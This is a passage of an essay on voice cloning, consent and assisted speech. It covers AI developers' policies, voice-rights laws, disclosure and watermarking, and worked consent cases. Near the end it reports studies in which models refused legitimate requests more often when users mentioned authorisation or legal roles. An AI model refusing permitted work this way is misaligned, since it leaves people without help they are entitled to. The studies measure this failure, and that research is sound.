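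The Spec's rules for agents include something quite like the standing permission Daniel gave. OpenAI wants the user and the model to agree on what the agent may do, how much it may spend and when it has to stop and ask. Each agreement must include a timer, and when it runs out, the agent does nothing more until the user confirms a new agreement. That is stricter than the yearly review at Boston Children's Hospital. But the user who confirms it isn't always the person the agent speaks for. If a daughter runs the account that speaks in her father's voice, she can renew the permission indefinitely without asking him.

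These policies mention disabled people mostly as possible victims. Anthropic forbids exploiting someone's disability and taking people's neural data without permission, which would protect someone like Casey Harrell, who speaks using electrodes in his brain. OpenAI forbids exploiting people's vulnerabilities. Neither company's usage policy mentions communication aids, or what counts as permission from a delegate or someone who can't speak. OpenAI grants approved partners exceptions to some rules, and a hospital could presumably ask for one.

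The penalties also suit only customers who can manage without the product for a while. Both companies can cut off an account they suspect of breaking the rules, and OpenAI offers an appeal. Losing access during an appeal is much worse for someone who speaks through the product than for someone who uses it to write, because it takes away their voice. Before suspending a speech device, a company should make sure the user has another voice available. If it suspects a problem only with new clones, it should block those and leave the existing voice working.

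### The case for broad rules

Developers have a good reply to much of this criticism, which is that a model in a text conversation can't tell whether the person typing is Mrs Hale, her attorney or a thief with her phone. If typing "she gave me permission" were enough to get a request approved, impostors would type it too. OpenAI makes a similar point about political persuasion in the Spec. If a man describes himself and asks the model to change his mind about a candidate, the model should decline to tailor its arguments to him, because anyone could pose as the person they wanted to manipulate.

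AI systems' failure to identify speakers is partly deliberate. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse to identify people from their voices, since a model that recognised every speaker would be a surveillance tool. This protects privacy but makes consent harder to verify. Most users would probably prefer an assistant that doesn't identify who is in the room.

A company can enforce a broad rule against deception, such as a ban on fraud, without finding out what a particular family agreed to. It can also look for patterns across conversations. One message that begins "Hi, it's Mum" looks ordinary, but five thousand nearly identical messages asking for money suggest a scam. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page describes combining automated systems with human review to find this kind of misuse.

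Because Claude usually can't verify who it is talking to, Anthropic's constitution suggests that it imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the reply that would work best across all of them. Most people who ask for a birthday text in a grandmother's name probably mean no harm, and a misused one would do little damage. Far fewer honest people need a script in which a named chief executive orders an urgent secret payment, so Claude can reasonably refuse that request or ask for better evidence.

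I̶t is a strong argument about models in conversation, but it proves less about the companies that build products around them.

According to OpenAI's release notes, since November 2026 its agents have had to show users the merchant, items and total before buying anything, and the user then approves the payment with a fingerprint or face scan. The phone checks the user's identity, so the model doesn't have to. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Privacy Policy Adds Age and Identity Verification Language for Claude Users* reports that an Anthropic privacy policy that took effect in July 2026 allows for identity checks.

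These checks identify the account holder, who may not be the person whose voice is copied. They also may not show that the account holder consents, since a helper can hold a phone up to the face of someone who can't turn away.

Google's policy lets a user start generating a real person's likeness in the Gemini app without proof of that person's consent. Google verifies the identity of the person depicted only if they complain afterwards, and they must pass this check to have the content reviewed. Complaints are open to adults who have a personal account and live where Google offers verification by selfie. The process covers images and videos, but there is no equivalent yet for voice recordings.

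The difficulty of verifying identity also doesn't explain why the policies leave out authorship and editing. The safeguards for drafts described in the previous section work no matter who is typing. Anthropic already requires businesses to disclose their AI agents. A developer could similarly require any business that speaks for its users to let them see and reject the words first.

Such a business is also often better placed than the developer to check consent. The maker of a speech device may have met the user and her therapist at set-up, and can record what she agreed to and who may help her. It can then give the model a short instruction, such as "speak what she selects, and don't accept new permissions from her son". With that instruction, the model doesn't have to infer what she allowed, though it still can't detect who is in the room.

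## What the law requires and what listeners must be told

A developer's usage policy binds only that developer's customers, but the law can give a voice's owner a claim against anyone who copies the voice, whatever software they used. The law can also impose a separate duty on callers to make disclosures to the listener, because a clone can mislead a listener even if the voice's owner agreed to every word.

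### American rights over a voice

Most American claims over a copied voice rest on the right of publicity, which each state defines for itself. *Explaining right of publicity* (Rijo, 2026) cites a count of 35 states that recognised it by 2020. Advertisers were the usual defendants long before voice cloning. Ford's advertising agency hired a backing singer to imitate Bette Midler. An appeal court ruled for Midler in 1988, and a jury later awarded her $400,000.

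Tennessee has one of the broadest statutes. The Tennessee General Assembly's *Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act of 2024* (2024), or ELVIS Act, gives every individual a property right in their voice, including simulations that people can readily identify as theirs. Using the voice to advertise, sell or raise funds requires consent. The owner can also sue anyone who makes the voice available to the public knowing that the owner didn't authorise it, even if nobody profits. News, criticism, satire and parody are exempt as far as the First Amendment protects them.

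A parent or guardian consents for a child, and executors or heirs consent for the dead. The Act doesn't say who consents for a living adult who has lost capacity. Counsel Stack's *Tenn. Code Ann. § 47-25-1103* (2026) shows that the owner can license or transfer the right, so someone with power of attorney over that adult's finances might claim the power to license the adult's voice along with other property. Such a licence would cover only the sound of the voice.

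The Act also makes a company liable if it knowingly distributes software whose main purpose is to produce "a particular, identifiable individual's" voice without authorisation. The provider of a general cloning service can argue that its software produces anybody's voice. A speech app built around one patient's clone fits the description much better, so its maker should keep good evidence that the patient agreed.

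According to Rijo, California's AB 2602 voids a contract clause that lets a digital replica replace a performer's in-person work if the clause doesn't describe the use in reasonably specific terms and the performer had no lawyer or union. The law might help the actor in the earlier example, whose audiobook clone later made debt-collection calls. But she would have to show that the calls replaced work she would otherwise have done in person, and it isn't obvious that they did.

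The NO FAKES Act, a federal bill, would give everyone control over digital replicas of their voice and appearance, as Donaldson (2026) explains in *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June 2026. The Free Speech Coalition's *NO FAKES Act of 2026 (US S.4591)* (2026) lists the bill's placement on the Senate calendar six days later as the latest action, so it is not yet law. According to the law firm CMS, individuals would face penalties of $5,000 for each work containing an unauthorised replica, and companies $25,000.

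Under the bill, a licence must be in writing, describe the intended uses and last no more than ten years while the person is alive. The time limit would prevent an actor from signing away her voice permanently, but it could cause trouble for patients, some of whom live with motor neurone disease for decades, as Sarah Ezekiel has. If a device company treated a patient's permission as a ten-year licence, it might ask him to renew when he could no longer sign. Congress could avoid this by exempting a person's use of his own voice.

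### Recordings made for another purpose

Lovo, one of the six products that Consumer Reports tested, is the defendant in *Lehrman v. Lovo*. The voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage allege that they were hired online to make recordings for limited purposes, such as research, and that Lovo sold clones of their voices under other names. In July 2025 a federal judge in New York decided which claims could go forward.

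In *The Law Speaks Up*, Anmolsingh (2025) reports that the judge dismissed the trademark claims because the actors' voices didn't function as trademarks and Lovo's advertising made clear that its voices were AI-generated. The judge also held that copyright protects a recording but not the voice on it. The contract claim survived, as did claims under sections 50 and 51 of New York's Civil Rights Law, which require written consent before anyone uses a living person's voice for advertising or trade. The judge didn't decide whether the actors' account is true.

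Lehrman and Sage recorded willingly, so proof that the voices were theirs and that they had agreed to record would not have settled the dispute. The dispute is about what the recordings were for, and none of the published consent phrases compared earlier specifies what a recording is for.

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 regulates the data used to make a voice clone. It covers "voiceprints", a term it doesn't define. A company must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release from the person or a legally authorised representative. It must also protect the data and delete it when the purpose is fulfilled, or within three years of the person's last contact with the company if that comes sooner. People can sue for $1,000 over a negligent violation and $5,000 over a reckless or intentional one.

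The speaker embeddings described earlier may well be voiceprints. A cloning company could argue that it uses them to reproduce a voice, not to identify anyone, but a service that compares two embeddings to verify a speaker can't make that argument. The service may therefore need written consent before running its consent check. The Act exempts information captured from a patient in a health care setting. This exemption probably covers a hospital that banks a patient's voice but may not cover a commercial company that later gets the recordings from the family.

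### Denmark, Cyprus, Japan and Britain

B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026) reports that Denmark's culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced a bill to ban sharing AI copies of people on 8 October 2026 and hoped it would take effect at New Year. The bill still needed parliament's approval, so reports that summer that Denmark had already passed such a law were wrong.

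The bill follows a political agreement from June 2025. The Danish government's earlier *Draft act amending the Copyright Act* would have required a person's consent before anyone made a realistic digital imitation of their voice or appearance available to the public. The protection would have covered everyone, including foreigners, and lasted until 50 years after the year of death. Under the clause, only the person imitated could consent, which leaves open who decides for someone who lacks the capacity to consent.

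Satire would remain legal unless it amounts to misinformation that seriously endangers others. Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) reports that the October bill also contains this exception. Stampe expects the line to be hard to draw. Someone had turned a photograph from her profile into a video of her appearing to speak, and she found such a clip intrusive even if it was labelled as satire.

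The draft applied only to publication, so it would not have covered a cloned voice on a private phone call. It was mainly meant to give people clear legal grounds for having imitations removed from social media. Cyprus has already adopted a similar right for every natural person, also lasting 50 years after death. It did so without public consultation or parliamentary debate, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Identity in the Age of Synthetic Doubles*.

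The voice actor Kenjiro Tsuda sued over a TikTok account that had used a voice like his to narrate more than 180 videos about urban legends. KSL's *Tokyo court grants legal protection to human voices in AI clone case* reports that on 30 September 2026 the Tokyo District Court recognised a right to one's voice for the first time in Japan. Judge Aya Takahashi called the voice "symbolic of individual personality, just like one's portrait". But she found infringement on the narrower ground that the account had obviously exploited the commercial appeal of Tsuda's voice, so someone whose voice has no commercial appeal would have trouble relying on the ruling. The court dismissed Tsuda's demand for deletion because the account had already closed.

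English law gives people no general right in their voice. A celebrity can sue over a false endorsement, and data protection law gives living people some control over recordings of themselves. In August 2026 more than 80 performers backed an open letter from the campaign Save Our Voices, which wants a statutory right. The News International's *Hollywood stars back UK campaign against AI voice cloning* (2026) reports the campaign's figure that 28 per cent of British adults believe a voice-cloning scam has targeted them. The true share could be higher or lower, because people are bad at recognising clones. A statutory right would do little about scammers, who are already breaking the law, but it would help more against companies that sell clones openly.

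| Law, as of December 2026 | Who may consent | Uses covered | After death | Ordinary people | Assisted speech |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tennessee, ELVIS Act (in force) | The owner; a minor's parent or guardian; executors or heirs | Commerce, fundraising, publication, some tools | At least 10 years, longer with commercial use | Yes | No special rule |
| California, AB 2602 (in force) | The performer | Replicas that replace in-person work | Not its subject | Anyone hired for such work | Not its subject |
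| California, AB 1836 (in force) | Whoever holds the dead person's rights | Replicas in films, recordings and similar works | 70 years | Only if the identity had commercial value | Not its subject |
| NO FAKES (Senate bill) | The owner, by written licence | Digital replicas | Up to 70 years in the 2025 text | Yes | Ten-year licences could cause problems |
| Illinois biometric law (in force) | The person or an authorised representative | Collecting and keeping voiceprints | No stated rule | Yes | Exempts patient data from health care settings |
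| New York, sections 50 and 51 (in force) | The living person, in writing | Advertising and trade | No; a separate statute covers some dead performers and personalities | Yes | No special rule |
| Denmark (bill; details from the earlier draft) | The person imitated | Publication | 50 years | Yes | No special rule; private calls fall outside it |
| Japan, Tsuda ruling | The voice's owner | Exploiting a voice's commercial appeal | Not decided | Probably not | Not at issue |
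| Britain (campaign only) | No specific right | No specific right | No specific right | No specific right | No specific right |

Rights based on consent do not stop a patient from speaking through a clone of her own voice, since the consent they require is hers. Nor do they stop a man from using his brother's donated voice with the brother's agreement. The weakness of these rights is that they provide little guidance on who can consent for a living adult who is no longer able to.

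How long the law protects a voice after death varies by state. Rijo lists 20 years in Virginia, 70 in California, 100 in Oklahoma and potentially no limit in Tennessee. Heirs in Tennessee lose their exclusive commercial right if they make no commercial use of the voice for two years after the first ten. A singer's estate can therefore keep the right for as long as it sells recordings, while a family that wants the voice left alone may lose it after twelve years. Heirs inherit the right even if they don't know what the dead person wanted, so their signature can protect an AI company from a lawsuit without being good evidence of that person's wishes.

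### Whether listeners can tell

French criminal law treats consent and disclosure as alternatives. *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (European Commission IP Helpdesk, 2026) describes the offence as spreading AI-generated audio of a person's words without their consent, when it is neither obvious nor expressly stated that the audio is artificial. That rule may work for published clips, but it wouldn't help the supplier who got a call from the sales manager's clone, because the manager had consented.

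He couldn't have relied on his ears. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones*, had people listen to pairs of recordings and judge whether the same person was speaking. When one recording was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, people said the voices matched about 80 per cent of the time. In another task, people judged whether single recordings were real and correctly identified AI voices only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

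Lavan, Irvine, Rosi and colleagues (2025), in *Voice Clones Sound Realistic but Not (Yet) Hyperrealistic*, played listeners 80 voices, half human and half AI-generated. Some of the AI voices were clones of real people, and others had no human original. Listeners judged 62 per cent of the human voices, 58 per cent of the clones and 41 per cent of the other AI voices to be human. At these rates, if half of the voices on a phone line were clones and the rest were human, a listener who judged a voice to be human would be right about 52 per cent of the time.

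The participants were listening to strangers, so neither experiment shows that a mother would be fooled by a clone of her son's voice. But they knew that some of the voices might be artificial and had nothing else to think about. A parent who hears a child crying for help is in a much worse position to judge, and cloning software has improved since the researchers made their samples.

### Labels in Europe and calls in America

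Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets disclosure duties that apply from 2 August 2026. A company that supplies an AI system for talking to people must design it to tell them they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. Companies whose systems generate audio or text must mark the output in a machine-readable form. Anyone who deploys a system to make a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial, although a satirical or artistic work needs only a notice that doesn't spoil it. Under amendments that the EU's Council and Parliament agreed in May 2026, companies had until 2 December to start marking output from generators already on the market in August.

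These duties fit assisted speech better than they might seem to. The Act doesn't count someone as a deployer when they use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so a patient who phones her sister has no duty to label her voice. At work she might lose that exemption. The Danish draft's summary of the Act defines a deepfake partly as content that "would falsely appear to be genuine or truthful", so she could argue that her speech isn't a deepfake because she typed and sent the words herself. The Act has no explicit exemption for such speech, though, and an employer's lawyer might prefer to label it rather than rely on that argument.

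In the United States, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 generally requires callers to get the consent of the person they are calling before using an artificial or prerecorded voice on a call to a mobile phone. In February 2024, weeks after the robocall in President Biden's voice, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial. The Supreme Court held in June 2025 that trial judges need not follow the FCC's reading of the statute, which makes the ruling less secure.

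The FCC's rules also require such a message to begin by identifying the business or person responsible for the call. The sales manager's clone could arguably comply by giving her name and company, which would strengthen the supplier's false belief that she was speaking. Under California's stricter rule, a live person must introduce a machine-dialled recorded message and say if it uses an artificial voice.

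Read literally, the 1991 Act could also require a disabled person who talks through a speech device to get a friend's prior consent before calling the friend's mobile. The FCC recognised this in August 2024, when it proposed a disclosure rule for AI-generated calls and an exemption for people with speech or hearing disabilities who use technology to talk on the phone. The FCC should adopt the exemption whatever happens to the rest of the proposal, because nobody should need prior consent to speak to a friend.

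### Watermarks and provenance data

The machine-readable marks that Article 50 requires can take two main forms, watermarks and provenance data. A watermark is an inaudible pattern that software adds to the sound itself and that a matching detector can find. Provenance data is a signed record attached to a file, which can state what tool made the file and who edited it. The signature reveals tampering, but the record is lost if someone removes it or re-records the audio.

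A watermark is harder to remove, but it can still be lost. Wen and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: How Robust Is Audio Watermarking in Generative AI Models?*, tested nine watermarking schemes against 22 kinds of removal attack and found that none survived every distortion. Phone networks can also damage a watermark, because they compress speech and discard some of its frequencies. A person who runs an openly released model on their own computer can leave the watermark out entirely. A missing watermark is therefore poor evidence that a voice is human.

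Neither kind of mark warns anyone during a call unless the phone checks for it and alerts the listener. They are mainly useful afterwards, when a platform, newspaper or investigator wants to know where a recording came from.

A mark that labels audio as synthetic does not show whether the voice's owner consented, since Ezekiel's own speech and a fraudster's copy of it could carry the same mark. A service could make the mark point to a consent record. AudioSeal, a watermarking system from Meta, has room for a 16-bit message, which allows 65,536 different values. That is enough to identify a company and a model version, but not to give every customer of a large service their own number. A personal number would also let strangers link one disabled person's recordings across every place she spoke.

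Even an anonymous mark poses a risk to AAC users. If banks and phone companies start to block every call that carries one, they will block people who have no other voice. They should use the mark as a reason to check unusual requests, such as a transfer to a new account, but should never hang up because of it.

### Should a disabled speaker have to announce the technology?

Requiring every synthetic voice to identify itself, as some would like, would force a woman who speaks by typing to tell each shop assistant and receptionist about her disability before she could ask a question. She isn't misleading them about who is speaking, since the words are her own. At two words a minute, she would need two and a half minutes to type "This is a synthetic voice." A stored phrase would be faster, but she would still have to begin every conversation by mentioning the machine.

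Disclosure can help some speakers. In *Effects of Perceived Disability on Persuasiveness of Computer-Synthesized Speech* (Stern, Mullennix and Wilson, 2002), people watched an actor make a persuasive appeal in either natural or synthetic speech. They rated natural speech more favourably and found it more persuasive, but the gap narrowed when they believed the actor had a speech disability. Synthetic voices in 2002 sounded much more robotic than modern clones, so the size of the effect may have changed. An AAC user may reasonably decide to open a phone call with "I talk through a device, so please give me time", which also explains the silence while she types. This is a good reason for her device to offer the phrase, but not to require it.

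Disclosing that AI helped write the words seems to reduce trust in the speaker. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments and finds that people who disclosed using AI in their work were trusted less than people who didn't. Trust fell further when someone else exposed the AI use, which is some argument for disclosing it.

Suspicion of AI use can be harmful even when it is mistaken. *Artificial Intelligence in Communication Impacts Language and Social Relationships* (Hohenstein et al., 2023) reports an experiment in which 219 pairs of people discussed a policy issue by text, some with suggested replies. People rated partners who used the suggestions as more cooperative, but they rated partners worse if they suspected them of using the suggestions.

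These two studies were not about AAC users. Listeners might be more forgiving of someone who needs the help, or less forgiving, like the people who credited John's speeches to his AAC device. A compulsory notice about AI help would reinforce that prejudice against AAC users who use AI, and those who don't would still face it even if no notice were given. It is fairest to let speakers decide whether to disclose AI help in ordinary conversation, and to require disclosure only where the listener would otherwise rely on something false.

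### Synthetic sound and machine-written words

To apply that rule, a designer has to track the source of the words separately from the source of the sound. An audio watermark can't do this, because it is the same whether the user typed every letter or a language model composed the whole reply. The EU Act's rules on text come closer. The marking duty doesn't apply to systems that assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter the user's input. That exemption would probably cover correcting a spelling, but probably not expanding "Tired, no visitors, Sunday" into an apology and an invitation. Publishers can also omit the label on AI-generated text that informs the public about a matter of public interest if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

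That last exception makes sense because there is little reason for a warning once a person has read the words and taken responsibility for them. It also fits a private conversation.

| Sound | Words | Example | What the listener should be told |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic | The speaker's own | A patient types to her sister | Nothing, unless she wants to explain |
| Synthetic | Suggested by AI, approved by the speaker | Bradford Smith picks the joke about carrots | Nothing in ordinary conversation |
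| Natural | Written by AI, approved by the speaker | A mayor reads out a speech | Usually nothing |
| Synthetic | Composed by AI with nobody approving each reply | A manager's clone phones a supplier | At the start, that an automated system is speaking and for whom |

In the middle two rows, the answer changes when the listener needs the speaker's own account, as a doctor or a court does. If the software suggested "a dull ache" and the patient accepted it, the doctor should know, so he can ask again without suggestions. The patient could tell him herself or let the device show him which words she typed.

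One device can move between these rows within a minute, as when it answers routine questions in a patient's cloned voice while she types. If her friend asks whether she has eaten and the device replies from her diary, he should know that she didn't choose the answer. The device should say "automatic reply" in a plainly different voice or show those words on a screen he can see. It should not add this notice when she presses "speak" on a sentence she wrote herself.

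## The full check applied to six requests

Before an assistant says anything in someone's voice, it has to work out what kind of request it has received, whose permission it needs and whose words it will speak. Announcing an automatic reply is the last step. The Scott-Morgan Foundation's *AI Bill of Rights* (2026), from a group that develops communication technology for severely disabled people, reduces the check to four questions about any message: where the language came from, what the person approved, how the message reached its listeners, and whom it represented on what authority.

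Those questions work well for tracing a message that has already gone out. An assistant deciding whether to speak needs an order that lets most people stop early:

1. Work out who will seem to stand behind the words, and whether listeners will be wrong about it. An obvious joke, or a draft that its signatory will read first, needs no proof of authority.
2. If the request does need someone's permission, look for evidence that came from that person, and check that it covers this use.
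3. If the person can't answer now, look for what they said earlier and whom they appointed.
4. Find out who supplied the words. The person should approve them, unless a standing permission covers them.
5. Tell listeners anything they would otherwise get wrong about who is speaking.
6. If the evidence falls short, offer the nearest help that doesn't need the missing permission.

How much evidence to ask for depends on what each kind of mistake would cost.

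### What a check costs and what it saves

Suppose 2 per cent of the requests that reach a cloning service are unauthorised. Letting one through does 1,000 units of harm on average, and refusing an honest customer does 10. The figures here are invented to show the method.

Allowing every request gives an expected loss of 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 per request, and refusing every request gives 0.98 × 10 = 9.8. A check that adds a loss of 1 per request, catches 90 per cent of impostors and blocks 3 per cent of owners gives a total of 1 + (0.02 × 0.1 × 1,000) + (0.98 × 0.03 × 10), or about 3.3, so it is well worth running.

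In live conversation through a communication aid, perhaps one sentence in a thousand is unauthorised, for example when a helper presses the wrong key. An unauthorised sentence does 100 units of harm, because the user can often correct it. Blocking a sentence she meant to say does 200 units of harm, because she may have no other way to talk.

| Policy | Cost per cloning request | Cost per sentence in live AAC conversation |
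| --- | --- | --- |
| Allow everything | 20 | 0.1 |
| Refuse everything | 9.8 | 199.8 |
| Check everything | 3.3 | 7.0 |

Checking each sentence results in seventy times as much total loss as leaving her alone. Nobody can measure exactly how much harm silencing someone does, but the conclusion doesn't depend on the estimate of 200. Even if blocking her did no harm, running the check would add a loss of 1 unit and prevent only 0.09 units of harm.

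The check therefore belongs at set-up. Over 10,000 sentences, allowing everything does 1,000 units of harm, while checking every sentence does about 70,000. A single set-up check that did 200 units of harm and prevented half of the unauthorised sentences would bring the total down to 700. At these error rates, checking one sentence becomes worthwhile only if an unauthorised one would do about 7,800 units of harm. An instruction to transfer her savings might do that much, but a remark about the weather will not.

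When the stakes are very high, refusing every request is better than running the check. If a false acceptance on the cloning service cost 100,000, as it might if someone used the cloned voice to order an urgent payment, the same check would cost about 201 per request, while refusing everything would still cost 9.8. The check would have to catch about 99.6 per cent of impostors to do better than refusal, and voice matching can't do that when impostors use cloned voices.

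Refusal also does less harm when the system offers a useful alternative. In the original example, if an alternative reduced the harm to an honest customer from 10 to 2, refusing every clone would have an expected harm of 1.96, less than running the check. This assumes that an impostor couldn't use the alternative to do harm, which is the main thing to check about it.

Existing services don't always match their checks to the stakes. *Alania-2* describes a Turkish system in which someone making an instant clone only has to state that the speaker agreed. The higher-quality professional clone also requires a live reading, a speaker match and separate consent to the biometric comparison. But an instant clone may be good enough to deceive a frightened parent over the phone.

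### An eye-gaze user wants three words expanded

A woman types "cold, window, please" with her eyes and asks her device to turn the words into a sentence. Her therapist confirmed at set-up that the device and the voice are hers, so the assistant doesn't need to ask about consent, only about what she means. It can privately show her "I'm cold. Please close the window" and "It's cold by the window. Please move me", then speak the one she selects without announcing that it used AI. If neither is right, it should offer to speak her three words as they are.

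Her selection is enough evidence for a remark like this, although it doesn't prove the sentence was what she wanted. *Multi-System Cognitive Steering for Generative Communication* (2026) puts eye-gaze typing at roughly ten words a minute, so typing either suggestion would take her most of a minute. The Scott-Morgan Foundation points out that a user may select a sentence because she prefers it, because it is close enough and lets her keep up with the conversation, or because correcting it would be too tiring.

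The assistant therefore shouldn't treat accepted suggestions as samples of her style. If it learns from sentences it wrote, it will gradually mistake its own habits for hers, a problem the foundation calls "authorship drift".

The stakes are much higher if she types "can't bear this" to a doctor. The device should speak exactly those words and let the doctor ask what she means. The foundation warns against software silently rewriting such a sentence as a request to withdraw treatment.

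### A daughter uploads her father's recordings after his stroke

Neither the recordings of the father's earlier voice nor his daughter's account of what she wants establishes that he consents. The assistant should ask whether anyone has asked him, how he answers questions now, and who would use the voice.

A stroke can damage language as well as speech, so the patient may say yes when he means no, or not follow an explanation of voice cloning. His therapist could demonstrate it instead by playing a recording of herself, then a clone of her voice saying something she never said, and asking whether he would like a clone of his own voice. This way, nobody has to copy his voice to find out whether he minds.

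A short note from the therapist, like the one described earlier for patients who can't speak, would be enough evidence. The service can then make a clone that works only on his own device, for messages he chooses. This restriction also limits the harm from a mistake, because a fraudster could do little with a voice locked to one tablet in a rehabilitation ward. His daughter needs his separate permission to write new messages in his voice.

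Without the note, the assistant can still help her find, clean and safely store the recordings, and it can suggest a stock voice for now. Some people recover a good deal in the months after a stroke, so waiting may let him answer for himself. Whichever service makes the clone, she should keep the original recordings. *Alania-2*'s developers delete uploaded recordings seven days after training, which protects privacy but would leave him without a copy if she hadn't kept one.

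### A user wants an agent to phone the bank in her own voice

Priya is logged in to her own account and asks her agent to ring the bank, using a clone of her voice that she made herself. The agent has good evidence that she authorised the call. The problem is that the person who answers will think Priya is on the line. If the bank recognises customers by voice, the clone might also pass a test meant to confirm she is there.

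Agents already make similar calls. PYMNTS's *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook* (2026) reports that xAI's agent phones businesses, negotiates bills and books appointments for paying subscribers, who bear the legal responsibility. Knowing who is responsible doesn't help a bank clerk decide during the call whether to trust the caller.

CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reports that banks have detected personal AI agents inside customers' accounts. According to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026), big American banks let outside agents see accounts but not move money on their own. An expert quoted in American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* said a bank needs to confirm, among other things, that it has the right human, that the right agent is acting for her, and that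 the agent has permission to act, but a familiar voice doesn't establish any of these.

The assistant should ask what Priya wants done. If she only wants to know why the bank declined her card, it can call the bank in a stock voice and say it is an automated assistant calling for her. She can join for the security questions or confirm through the bank's app. If the bank won't talk to an automated assistant, it can wait on hold and call her when a person picks up, which may be most of what she wanted.

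If Priya has no speech and types every sentence herself, she may use her clone without announcing it. The bank still has to verify her by some means other than her voice. The Scott-Morgan Foundation argues that people who use assistive AI shouldn't have to speak naturally, appear on video or disclose a medical condition to prove that they authorised a message. A confirmation in the bank's app would require none of these.

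### An employee wants a message in the chief executive's voice

An employee in communications asks for a New Year greeting to the staff in the chief executive's voice. He pastes in an email in which the chief executive appears to approve it. The assistant has only the text he pasted, and its style is weak evidence that the chief executive wrote it. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), which tests imitation from a single writing sample, cites a 2023 Europol warning that fraudsters could use language models to copy particular people's styles.

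The assistant should ask for the final text and where the message will go, then send the text through the company's own system for the chief executive to approve from her account. If she approves it, the assistant can record exactly that text and label the recording as a synthetic version of her voice. While it waits, it can draft the greeting for her to record on her phone, which would take her half a minute and probably please the staff more.

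If the message asks the accounts department for an urgent payment, the assistant shouldn't produce it in her voice, even with her approval. The department would get used to obeying orders in a cloned voice, and the next one may come from a fraudster. The employee can write in his own name, and she can approve the payment in the company's finance system. The department should confirm the payment by calling her on a number it already has.

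### A widow wants a wedding toast from her late husband

The Boston Children's Hospital handout quotes a relative who had the same wish. The assistant should ask the widow whether her husband ever said what he wanted done with his voice, whether he named anyone to look after it, and how their daughter feels about hearing it on her wedding day. She can't easily walk out of her own wedding, so a surprise would be unkind even if the toast were lovely.

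A recorded wish is enough if it covers new sentences, but permission to keep his recordings isn't. One patient in the Boston handout was content for their recordings to be kept, but compared using their voice to express new thoughts to doctoring a photograph.

The Scott-Morgan Foundation holds that if he left no instructions, a system should not assume permission to generate anything new in his name. That rule would have forbidden J's eulogy, but it makes sense for a company that handles thousands of such requests and can't interview anybody's friends. An assistant with only the widow's message should follow the rule until it learns more.

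Meanwhile, the system can help the widow find a real recording, perhaps of him telling a story about their daughter as a child, and write her a toast built around it. If he did leave permission, or those who knew him best make a good case and the daughter agrees, the new words should stay close to things he used to say, and the widow should introduce them as words she wrote. The toast shouldn't give his blessing to a son-in-law he never met, even if guests might enjoy hearing it, because the daughter could spend years believing he gave it.

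### A satirist wants a politician's voice

Nobody should need a politician's permission to mock him, so the assistant looks at the script and the likely audience. It should ask where the piece will appear and whether someone could cut a ten-second clip from it that passes as real. The satirist's credentials don't matter, since anyone can write satire and even a famous comedian's script can mislead voters.

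The assistant can write the sketch whether or not the voice clone is allowed. If the provider's rules and local law allow the clone, the assistant can also produce the audio, with an absurdity in nearly every sentence and a spoken label at the start and in the middle. A false announcement that polling stations will close early is different, because voters may act on it before anyone corrects it. For a script that falls between these, the assistant can suggest making it sillier or using a narrator or an obviously caricatured voice.

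Software can help with this distinction. *AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) describes a filter that scores the voice and the words separately. A rule can then block a clip only if it scores high on both, for example as a public figure's voice and as misinformation. On a test of speech that combined risky voices with risky content, the filter got both labels right 83 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for Google's Gemini 3 and 29 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-Audio. Satire is hard for such a filter because a good sketch is full of false statements. The researchers also included harmless clips with alarming features, some from news and entertainment, to check whether a filter blocks too much.

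### Matched requests

A tester can check whether an assistant applies the procedure well by writing pairs of requests that differ only in the fact that makes one of them authorised. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025), a benchmark of 580 general safety prompts, uses a similar method for some of its prompts, removing or changing whatever made the safe version safe.

For the father's recordings, the authorised request would come with a verified note from his therapist confirming that he agreed. In the unauthorised version, the note would record that he shook his head. The daughter's message and the audio would be the same in both, so an assistant that judged by her tone or by the word "clone" would treat the two requests alike and get one wrong.

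A third version should contain no note, only the daughter's statement that he agreed. The assistant should ask for better evidence and offer the help that doesn't require it. Her statement shouldn't make the assistant more suspicious than it would be if she had said nothing about consent, but there is evidence that models can react this way.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests from students defending computer networks in an official competition. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2 per cent of the requests, though all were legitimate. They refused 21.8 per cent of those that mentioned authorisation and 11.6 per cent of the rest. When the researchers removed the mention from the same requests, refusals fell to 13.7 per cent. This suggests that the mention itself led to refusals, although students might also have mentioned authorisation mainly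 when their requests sounded dangerous.

In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in small models that run on a user's own computer. They gave four models harmless prompts with and without an opening such as "I am a defense lawyer". Three refused significantly more often with the opening, and the fourth rarely refused either way. On paragraphs from Swiss court judgments, a claim to work for a supreme court raised one model's refusal rate in English from 18.8 to 69.0 per cent.

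Neither experiment involved voices, and the models were small or old, so the percentages don't apply to today's leading assistants. But "my father agreed" is the same kind of unverifiable claim, and a speech device that keeps its user's conversations private may well run a small model. The size of the effect also varied between English, French and German, so an English-only test could miss it.

### Reporting both kinds of error

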